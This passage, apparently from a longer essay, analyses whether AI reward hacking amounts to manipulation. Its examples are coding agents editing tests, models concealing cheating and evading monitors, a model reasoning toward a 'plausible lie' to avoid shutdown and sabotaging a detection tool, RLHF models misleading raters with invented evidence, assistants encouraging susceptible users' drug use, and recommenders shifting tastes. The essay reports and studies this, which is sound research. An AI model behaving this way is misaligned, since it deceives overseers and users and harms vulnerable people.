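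The difference matters on nearly every account of manipulation. The first agent has no aim that concerns a person, so it is not a manipulator on Baron's account. It isn't one on Klenk's indifference view either, because although it is indifferent to the user's reasons, a manipulator on that view must also be trying to get someone to think, feel or do something. Pepp et al.'s explanatory condition does not mention intent, but the first agent doesn't meet it either if it learned to edit tests in an automated training process, where passing tests earned reward and there was no user to mislead. The second agent uses trickery to influence a person, which is a standard case of manipulation.

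The simplified test goes wrong when an agent has two reasons for an act, each sufficient on its own. Someone might cycle to work both for the exercise and to save the bus fare. If either were assured, he would still cycle for the other, so he would seem to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by also considering what he would do if several effects were assured together. If he would take the bus if both were assured, but not if only one were, he intends both.

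A coding agent may also intend neither of its effects. If it kept editing tests that would pass anyway, the editing would be a habit, like the movement of the robot hand. An evaluator could check for such a habit by telling the agent that the run will count as a pass whatever it does. To test for an intention towards the user, she could tell it that nobody will read or use the code. The agent would have to believe her, and a model that suspects it is being evaluated may not. Højmark and his colleagues trained beliefs about the grader into o3 for this reason.

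### What an agent's stated reasoning can show

Reading what an agent writes as it works is a quicker way to find out what it intends. In the task where o3 redefined equality, it wrote in its notes that this would "make the validator believe every element matches". The validator is a program, so this sentence is not about what a person believes. The notes are still good evidence that o3 intended the test to pass, because o3 described the trick as a way to get that result.

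o3 might have written one thing in its notes and something else in its private reasoning, which outsiders cannot normally see. METR was able to check this to some extent. It built an automatic classifier to look for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran the classifier on a subset of 2,752 queries that METR had made to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the reasoning from the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 others chosen at random. In every case that METR examined, the private reasoning closely matched what the model had said in its output.

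Neither the notes nor METR's account of them suggests that o3 wanted to convince a user of anything. METR found o3 very open about its methods. In the graphics task, o3 left a code comment labeling one part a "shortcut path". An agent that wanted a reader to take the code for honest work would have had good reason to remove that comment.

The absence of a stated aim is still weaker evidence than its presence. Gomez cites research in which models used information that they never mentioned in their visible reasoning. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses and, in the worst case, to keep the evidence out of its reasoning.

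Reasoning about a grader is not in itself cheating either. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. The definition of oversight gaming does not require the model to deceive anyone, though it sounds close to deception because a result has meaning only for those who interpret it. The agent in the example that cares only about the passing test could therefore meet the definition.

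By 2026, some models were less open than o3 had been. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

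Someone who denies cheating usually wants to be believed, and if a model's denial has that purpose, it is an attempt to influence a person. But the denial is a separate act from the cheating. A schoolboy may copy an answer only for the mark, expecting nobody to check, and then lie when his teacher asks about it. His intent to deceive the teacher when he lies does not show that he had that intent when he copied. A model's denial may also be a mistake, since o3 sometimes failed to recognise that its own hacks went against what the user wanted.

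Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors. These monitors are often language models themselves, so evading one does not show that the model meant to affect the people who read the monitor's reports.

### What happens when hacking is allowed

The most informative experiment on how cheating at tests relates to misleading people is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by researchers at Anthropic in November 2025. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and they wanted to know what else it would learn.

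The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model attempted sabotage and deception, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it tried in about 12 per cent of attempts to weaken a tool for detecting misbehaviour. When they asked about its goals, it privately reasoned towards a misleading answer about half the time. In one example, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it settled on what it called a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people.

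Further training on human feedback helped only in part. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work.

The researchers also changed the instructions that the model saw during reinforcement learning. Some versions said that hacking was allowed. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases by the end of training, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Instructions that strictly forbade hacking increased this misconduct. This is compatible with Gomez's finding that a written policy reduces hacking, because her models were already trained and the policy only told them what to do. In Anthropic's experiment, training kept rewarding the model for doing what the instructions forbade, so it also rewarded disobedience.

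The model made much the same edits with permission as without it, but with permission they were no longer cheating. Similarly, a punch that would be assault in the street is not assault in a boxing match. Cheating at a task means breaking its rules, and the person who sets the task can change those rules. The model with permission was still reward hacking in the sense that it exploited a misspecified reward, since Anthropic would presumably have preferred to reward working code, but it no longer gamed the task as the instructions defined it.

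It is less obvious why permission should affect a model's later behaviour in situations unrelated to programming tests. The Decoder reports the researchers' theory that a model which treats hacking as allowed stops generalising from it to deception and sabotage. This could happen even if the model has no conscience, because in the text that language models learn from, people who cheat in one way often lie and betray others too. Training that rewards edits to tests may therefore strengthen this whole pattern of behaviour if the edits are forbidden, but only the editing itself if they are permitted.

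What the instructions said seems to have mattered. If the permission had worked only as a label, so that the model learned to misbehave when it saw those words and behaved well when they were missing, a strict warning should have worked just as well, but it made things worse.

Permission also affects what a user can infer from a passing test. If she has told an agent that it may edit the tests, a pass gives her no reason to think the code works, so an agent that edits them does not mislead her. A test result can mislead only someone who assumes that the agent had to write working code to pass.

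Anthropic followed up the experiment in August 2026. According to Exame (2026), a model that had learned to exploit known loopholes in programming environments later escaped from an isolated area and sought credentials in simulated cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic had designed the study to investigate such behaviour.

The lie about wanting to help people is quite different from the edits that came before it, because the model intended the lie to influence the questioner. By its own reasoning, it lied so that she would not find out its goal and have it shut down. If she had already been convinced that it was harmless, it would have had no need to lie. In the 2025 experiment, learning to cheat made such lies more common. But the models that had permission to cheat still beat the tests almost every time and misbehaved far less in other ways. If intending to beat a test already involved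 intending to mislead someone, permission could not have reduced the intent to mislead while the models kept beating the tests.

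## Assistants trained on human approval

An assistant trained on human approval can raise its reward by influencing the people who rate it, whereas a coding agent can make a test pass without affecting what anyone believes. Developers collect this feedback from paid raters and from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### Convincing the raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on raters' choices, affects raters' judgement. It used two tasks with known right answers to compare what raters approved with what was correct.

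In the reading task, the model got a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests. The 35 reading raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programming raters were students with experience in the programming language. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

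For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they automatically rewarded the model if its code passed the puzzle's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

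Training made the models' answers barely more accurate, but raters approved of them more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

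The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Over all the questions, the error rate of raters in the first row rose from 42.9 per cent before training to 58.5 per cent after it, which is worse than random guessing.

Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. A few gullible raters don't account for the result either, since between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the comparison, made more mistakes with the trained model.

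Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. The trained version was more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters gave up following its logic and relied on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. For one puzzle, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but its code was clear enough for raters to find the mistake easily.

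### Whether convincing people explains the behaviour

These raters were real people with false beliefs. To meet the explanatory condition, the models must also have behaved as they did partly because such behaviour convinces people. Wen and colleagues helped to settle whether this was so by retraining the models with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the original rewards. The persuasiveness of the wrong answers therefore depended largely on the reward.

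However, the programming model never received rewards from people or from a reward model trained on data from people. Its code became common because it passed two simple tests, and the code later misled raters because their tests were similar. A forger who adjusts his banknotes until a shop's scanner accepts them may also fool cashiers who check the same features, but the notes look as they do because of the scanner. The programming result is therefore reward hacking that happens to mislead people, and it is doubtful whether it meets the condition.

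The reading model more plausibly meets it. Its reward models had learned from people's judgements, so they gave high scores to the kinds of argument that people had found convincing. It seems reasonable to say that the model's arguments exist because of their effect on people, even though those people had read arguments by other writers and this model had convinced nobody during training. Similarly, a young firefly's first flash exists because of its effect on prey, though she has never caught anything, because flashes of that kind worked for her ancestors.

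Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". They mean unintended by the developers, which leaves open whether the model intended it.

### Judging from a partial view

A rater with three minutes can't check a long passage thoroughly, so she has to judge it partly by appearance. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In one example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer. It can let error messages appear in a log or add a command that hides them. The rater sees only the log. If the log does not mention a package, she cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

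She has to judge the silent log by what she thinks probably happened. Under the assumptions Lang and colleagues make, training then treats the following quantity as if it were the true value of what the assistant did:

apparent value = average true value of the events that could have produced what the rater saw, weighted by how likely she thinks each is

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 to the user and making no attempt is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user doesn't know what went wrong. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is silent, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant made no attempt and that it hid a failure, so silence has an apparent value of −3. The assistant's options compare like this:

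| What the assistant does | True value on average | Apparent value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, showing errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, hiding errors | 2 | 3.5 |
| Makes no attempt | 0 | −3 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but hiding them gets the best ratings, because the rater gives −5 when she sees a failure and −3 when she sees nothing. A more suspicious rater would remove this advantage only if she thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as no attempt.

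Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it relative to another policy if it gets better ratings and leads the rater to overestimate it by more on average. They also describe a fault called overjustification, in which a system does worse work to correct an underestimate. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to her supervisor how much she did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-rated policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't the best rated, then the best-rated one must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened.

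Overjustification shows that a system can exploit a person's judgement without trickery. The student's behaviour is a problem because it wastes the meeting, but everything she says may be true, and the supervisor ends up with a more accurate idea of her work. It would be hard to define manipulation to include her behaviour without also including most honest attempts to make a good impression.

The theorem assumes that the rater doesn't know what the system has learned to do, but it doesn't assume that the system has beliefs or plans. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average even if she saw nothing. No real rater knows that much about a language model, and hiding works because she doesn't. The assistant in the example gains because the rater believes it might not have tried.

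One remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the rater could and couldn't see, so that it can take this into account when interpreting her ratings. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors because the ratings did not contain enough information to show that hiding them was bad.

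### Learning which users to flatter

An assistant normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. It often knows a good deal about its users, from earlier messages or stored notes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training can do with that information. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and put it into four simulated settings:

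- In the therapy setting, users felt drawn to something harmful, such as drinking, theft or violence, and gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged them.
- In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, room, table or ticket. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time. If they did it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
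- In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their own opinions.

Language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the assistant's replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated model then held a new round of conversations.

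Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant told a chef who was nervous about a critic's visit that a small dose of heroin was a great idea. It told a couple that they had a table for their anniversary, although the restaurant's booking system was down. It suggested to a transplant patient that missing one dose of his medication would not make much difference. Google's larger Gemma 2 models learned similar behaviour.

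Not everyone who asks a chatbot for help with an addiction will reward it for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. The other users gave better ratings to sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and behaved well with everyone else.

To show the difference, the researchers wrote two versions of a user called Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both sent the same message. When the notes on Mateo described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the assistant offered to help him do so. When the notes described him as easily influenced by the assistant, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout at them more.

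Williams and colleagues wondered whether such notes made susceptible users too easy to identify, so they tried other clues in follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another, there were no notes and both groups began with the same messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It made more mistakes but still behaved much worse with susceptible users. In the two versions with the least information, about 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with about 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

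The colours make the results harder to interpret, because liking red does not make a person easier to influence. A human manipulator might pick out gullible people because he understands gullibility, but the model needed only a cue that correlated with high ratings.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

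The tests missed most of the problem. Models that encouraged drug use or lied about bookings often scored no worse than before training, and the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same as the original. This is unsurprising, because the tests did not include the clues that set off that model's harmful behaviour.

The researchers also had another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. In the booking setting, they gave this judge the failed tool calls and told it that hiding an error was deceptive. The assistant stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user, for example, had mentioned that subtitles might be tiring at a film festival. After the tool failed, the assistant agreed and suggested trying a short film or a trailer before committing to a weekend pass.

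This reply is harder to classify than the lie, because subtitles can be tiring and the user had raised the worry himself. But the assistant dwelt on the worry because it could not make the booking, and it did not tell him so. Like the doctor who gave his patient only the discouraging statistic, the assistant tricked the user by changing what he treated as important. A judge who looks for false statements will probably miss this kind of trickery.

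### Simulated users and real ones

The users in these experiments were simulated, so strictly speaking the assistants manipulated no one. The results show that if some users reward an assistant for deceiving them or encouraging them to do harmful things, the assistant can learn through training to identify and exploit those users. The experiments don't show how common such users are.

Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out well. They reply that their argument holds if even a small share of real users behave like the susceptible simulated ones. This is partly persuasive, since some people surely do prefer encouragement to good advice. But the simulated users were also unusually consistent. Real people click a thumbs-up button for many reasons and usually don't click anything,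 so a pattern that covers 2 per cent of users might be much harder to learn from real feedback.

Users can also give high ratings because they are pleased rather than deceived. The simulated therapy users had notes calling them gullible, but Williams and colleagues point out that their feedback wasn't gullible. They gave high ratings to replies that supported what they already wanted to do. In the booking setting, by contrast, the user gave a high rating because she believed something false. Training on the booking users' ratings therefore rewarded deception directly, while training on the therapy users' ratings rewarded flattery that would have been bad for them whether or not it changed their minds.

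An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 provides some evidence about real users. It made the model, then widely used in ChatGPT, flatter people and agree with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small trial with users had gone well, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

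The episode suggests that real users' feedback can favour flattery. It is much weaker evidence of anything like the targeting of the 2 per cent, because users in general noticed the flattery and many complained. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

### Whether flattery is only a style

A sceptic might say that a flattering assistant isn't manipulating anybody. It has learned a way of talking, much as another model has learned to write long answers. Wang and colleagues lend this view some support, arguing that when developers compress everything people value into a single score, the score retains only a few easily measured traits, such as length, politeness and agreement. Adding more of these traits is easier for a model than improving its reasoning, so training tends to increase them.

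This is a plausible account of how sycophancy develops, but a learned style can still be manipulative. Imagine a clothes shop that gives its staff a bonus for every sale. Salespeople who tell customers that everything suits them sell more, so the habit spreads, and after a year nobody thinks about it. The compliments have become a style, but they are still there because they get people to buy clothes that don't suit them. If manipulation doesn't require intent, the customers can reasonably complain that they were manipulated, even if no salesperson was scheming.

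The objection is stronger when a model learned its style for some reason other than the style's effect on people. Models also learn from text in which people flatter each other, and Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from this text and how much from reinforcement learning. An assistant that flatters only because it imitates such text is a doubtful case under the explanatory condition, for the same reason as a model that copies other people's guilt trips. Raters may also have approved of polite answers because those answers happened to be better, and the reward model may then have learned to give high scores for politeness itself.

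The assistant treated the two versions of Mateo differently, so some of this behaviour is more than a fixed flattering style, which would have flattered both. But a style can vary with circumstances, as when someone speaks more slowly to foreigners, and the experiment with colours suggests that a simple association may be enough to produce such a difference. The difference in treatment is good evidence that the behaviour exists because of how particular users respond, but much weaker evidence that the model understands why they respond that way.

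### Where the accounts disagree

The reading task is the clearest case of reward hacking that is also manipulation. The model's reward rose without its answers becoming much more accurate, and it convinced human raters of false claims with invented evidence, which is trickery by any ordinary standard. The robot hand also gave people a false belief, but it did so by blocking a camera, while the reading model presented bad reasons as good ones.

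This conclusion depends on judging trickery by objective standards, because the reading model may have no view about what its raters ought to believe. Pepp and her co-authors do not require a manipulator to have such a view, so they should call the model manipulative if they accept that the influence can work through a reward model.

Klenk's indifference view gives a less certain answer because it requires an aim. One could say that training supplies the aim, since it selected the model's arguments for winning approval. The view then applies very widely. The receptive version of Mateo got patient, sensible advice and the other version got terrible advice, in both cases because similar users had given that kind of advice good ratings. If training can supply an aim, the assistant was equally indifferent to both men's reasons and manipulated both.

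Most people would say that it manipulated only the second, and the trickery account implies the same. But the indifference view does show why the first should worry. He has no assurance that the advice will stay good, because a change in the notes about him would be enough to change it.

If the simulated users had been people, the accounts would give roughly these verdicts:

| Behaviour | Trickery, by objective standards | Indifference view, if training can supply an aim | Accounts that require intent |
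|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing raters of a wrong answer | Manipulation | Manipulation | No clear evidence of intent |
| Confirming a booking that failed | Manipulation | Manipulation | Unclear |
| Encouraging a susceptible user's addiction | Manipulation | Manipulation | Some evidence of intent |
| Giving good advice to a receptive user | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Probably not manipulation |

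Some reward hacking is therefore manipulation on accounts that don't require intent. On accounts that do, such as Baron's, the answer depends on what the models intended, and the evidence about that is mixed.

### What the private reasoning showed

Wen and colleagues used a probe to look for signs of deceit inside their programming model. A probe is a small program that reads a network's internal activity to tell one state from another. A probe of this kind had worked almost perfectly on a different model, which was deliberately trained to write flawed code on a certain trigger, detecting when it was doing so. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained in the ordinary way. That model might have had no deceptive state to find, or its state might have been unlike the one the probe could recognise.

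Williams and colleagues had more direct evidence. They let a model trained in the therapy setting, with 10 per cent of users susceptible, reason in private before it replied. One user, Pedro, had gone three days without methamphetamine and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week. When the notes on Pedro described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that it should "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", and planned to make the drug sound necessary and leave out its harms. When the notes described him as open to other ways of coping, the model planned to remind him of the dangers and suggest alternatives.

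A person who wrote down the first plan would clearly intend to influence Pedro, and leaving out the harm would be part of the method. But the model usually claimed to be acting for the user's good. If it sincerely believed the drug was good for Pedro, it might be excused under Noggle's original account, as Janice's anxious father is. That belief is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid mentioning the harm, though, and in rare cases the model did not claim to be acting for the user's good at all. With one user, it wrote that its goal was to exploit his vulnerabilities and keep control over him.

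These passages are weaker evidence of intent than they look, because the researchers had to push hard to get them. Under milder instructions the model's reasoning was vague, so they told it to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation. A model told to name a motive will name one, whether or not it had one before. As with coding agents, the written reasoning may also be incomplete or inaccurate. Williams and colleagues suggest that training taught the model how to treat susceptible users, and that the model then constructed reasons for doing so. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, such as a drinker finding a reason for another glass, but draw no firm conclusion about intent.

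A better test would change what the model could gain. Researchers could tell it that Pedro had already given his final rating and would not be coming back, while keeping his message and the notes about him the same. If the model had been misleading him to win his approval, it should no longer have a reason to hide the harm, and its advice should improve. If it still recommended the drug, habit would be the more likely explanation, though the model might also have some other reason to get Pedro to take it.

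## Recommender systems that change what people like

The flattering assistants mostly raised their ratings by telling users what they already wanted to hear. A system that interacts with the same person repeatedly can also raise its score by changing what that person wants. The usual example is a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Companies often train these programs on clicks, likes or viewing time.

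Recommenders traditionally served users' current wishes, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards rewarding recommenders for engagement over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues' paper on the four axes of manipulation says one of the original motives was to reduce clickbait, since a headline that tricks someone into clicking today may put her off coming back. But a system rewarded for later clicks can also earn reward by changing what she likes.

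### Giving up clicks now

Suppose a video site makes one recommendation to Nadia on each of two visits. She likes gardening videos and has a mild interest in true crime. If the site recommends true crime on her first visit, she comes back with a much stronger taste for it. The chances that she clicks, with invented numbers, are:

| Nadia's taste | Gardening video | True-crime video |
|---|---|---|
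| Original | 50% | 30% |
| After a true-crime recommendation | 20% | 90% |

A short-sighted system, rewarded only for the next click, recommends gardening both times and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks on average. A far-sighted system, rewarded for the total clicks from both visits, recommends true crime both times and averages 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. It gets 0.2 fewer clicks than the short-sighted system on the first visit but 0.4 more on the second.

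Reinforcement learning usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. True crime is the better plan if

0.3 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which holds when γ is greater than 0.5. More visits make the shift more attractive, because the system pays the cost once and collects the gain every time. If the visits went on for ever, any γ above one third would be enough.

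A taste can be easier to satisfy because the site has more content for it, or because people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones. Neither reason has much to do with whether the taste is good for Nadia. The system's reward would be 1.2 whether she came to enjoy true crime more than she ever enjoyed gardening or watched it compulsively and slept badly.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

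Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to look for such incentives without knowing any click rates. They use causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for the reward and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. If we treat the plan for both visits as one decision, the main arrows in Nadia's case are:

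recommendations → Nadia's later taste → clicks

recommendations → clicks

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to the reward through that variable. "Instrumental" means that controlling the variable is a way of getting reward. Nadia's later taste is on such a path. Her original taste is not, because the system cannot change it. If her sleep has no effect on her clicks, it isn't on such a path either, so any harm to it would be a side effect.

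The definition behind this criterion compares the best plan, which earns 1.2 clicks, with a hypothetical version in which everything is the same except that Nadia's taste develops as it would have under the gardening plan. She still gets two true-crime recommendations, but with her original taste they earn only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 clicks. Without the change in her taste, the total falls by half, so there is a control incentive on her taste.

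The diagram shows that there is a control incentive, but not whether it favours changing Nadia's taste or leaving it alone. If her new taste led her to click on true crime only 60 per cent of the time, the true-crime plan would earn 0.9 and gardening would be better. The arrows would be the same, but the incentive would favour leaving her taste alone. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what causes what.

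### Taking the route away

One remedy they suggest is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of what the user liked at the start. Changing Nadia's taste would then earn no reward. The true-crime plan would score 0.6 and the gardening plan 1.0. But Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that a user who became interested in politics of her own accord would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

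Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a more general version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the designers choose a default behaviour, estimate how the user's taste would develop under it, and score every action as if her taste had developed that way. The default might be a policy they trust, or they might assume that her taste stays as it is now.

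They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path for a reward of 1, but it will take the short path if the person has fallen in for some other reason. Similarly, if a friend got Nadia interested in true crime, the system could recommend it to her.

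A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to change Nadia's taste or to preserve it. By contrast, Ward and colleagues note that penalising a system for any effect on users' preferences gives it a reason to stop people from developing new interests.

However, a system can change people without having any incentive to do so. Farquhar and his co-authors tried their method on a simulated news service whose users, by assumption, became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. If the articles that most interest someone also radicalise her, a system that only recommends what interests her will radicalise her. For this reason, Ward and colleagues accept that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers.

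The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Nobody can observe how Nadia's taste would have developed under the default while she receives different recommendations, so designers have to rely on a model of her. They also have to make an ethical judgment about which parts of a person count as delicate.

### What simulated users show

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested far-sighted training on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users chose less randomly when their preferences lay near certain directions, so a system could get more engagement by shifting their preferences toward those directions. The researchers scored the content users chose against their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

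| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, rewarded on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted system shifted preferences too, though less. Rewarding the system on all three measures largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement somewhat.

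These figures show that training can produce the strategy from Nadia's example, but not how often it would, because the researchers deliberately built a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. The simulated users also followed a model from economics in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to hold, and real tastes may change in other ways.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found a similar strategy with political content. Their system recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Drawing on research on social media, they assumed that seeing content from the opposing side strengthens people's preference for content from their own side. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then mostly showed them right-wing articles,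 which they seldom clicked on but which made them more likely to click on left-wing articles later. It did something similar to right-wing users, but not to the centrist user. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, but the system learned to exploit it through training.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that rewarding a system only for immediate results may not solve the problem. In one test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Agents rewarded only for the present round usually learned not to make this sacrifice. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to make the sacrifice, although they were still rewarded only for the present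 round. One reason is that this selection can favour agents whose earlier sacrifices are raising their current scores.

They also applied this selection to a simulated news recommender. It made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Some drift was built into the simulation, as in the later work by Farquhar and his co-authors, so the finding is only that drift increased.

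Companies may do something similar without meaning to. A team might train every version of its recommender on immediate clicks, compare the versions over several months and keep the one with the best long-term figures. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this cycle of retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation even without reinforcement learning.

### What field studies show

There is much less evidence about real users. Most large recommenders are proprietary, and their owners have little reason to let outsiders look for manipulation. Companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their systems had learned to favour such posts, although people also post more of whatever gets attention.

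*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and their feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a recommender can make a brief influence last. But the campaign caused the initial change, and the recommender may have detected interests that people already had.

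*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that experiments on whether recommenders narrow what people consume often conflict, and that they tend to observe people only for short periods. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and his colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were. This counts against large, quick effects on political attitudes, but it is weaker evidence about slow changes in taste. People who had used ranked feeds for years may also have already been influenced by them.

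Even very large experiments can fail to show whether recommendations change people's tastes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix made certain kinds of title more prominent for groups of about a million users each. If people watch more of what a service promotes, their tastes may have changed, or they may be choosing from what they see. To find out which, researchers would have to restore the old recommendations and check whether the new habits persisted.

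So it is plausible that real recommenders change people's tastes for the sake of engagement, but nobody has clearly shown it.

### Whether an incentive is enough

A system with an incentive to change people doesn't manipulate them if it never acts on that incentive, and the short-sighted agents that Krueger and his co-authors trained usually did not act on theirs. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test of whether a system is acting on its incentive. A recommender "exploits" its influence if it would have learned to behave differently in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This test is close to the explanatory condition.

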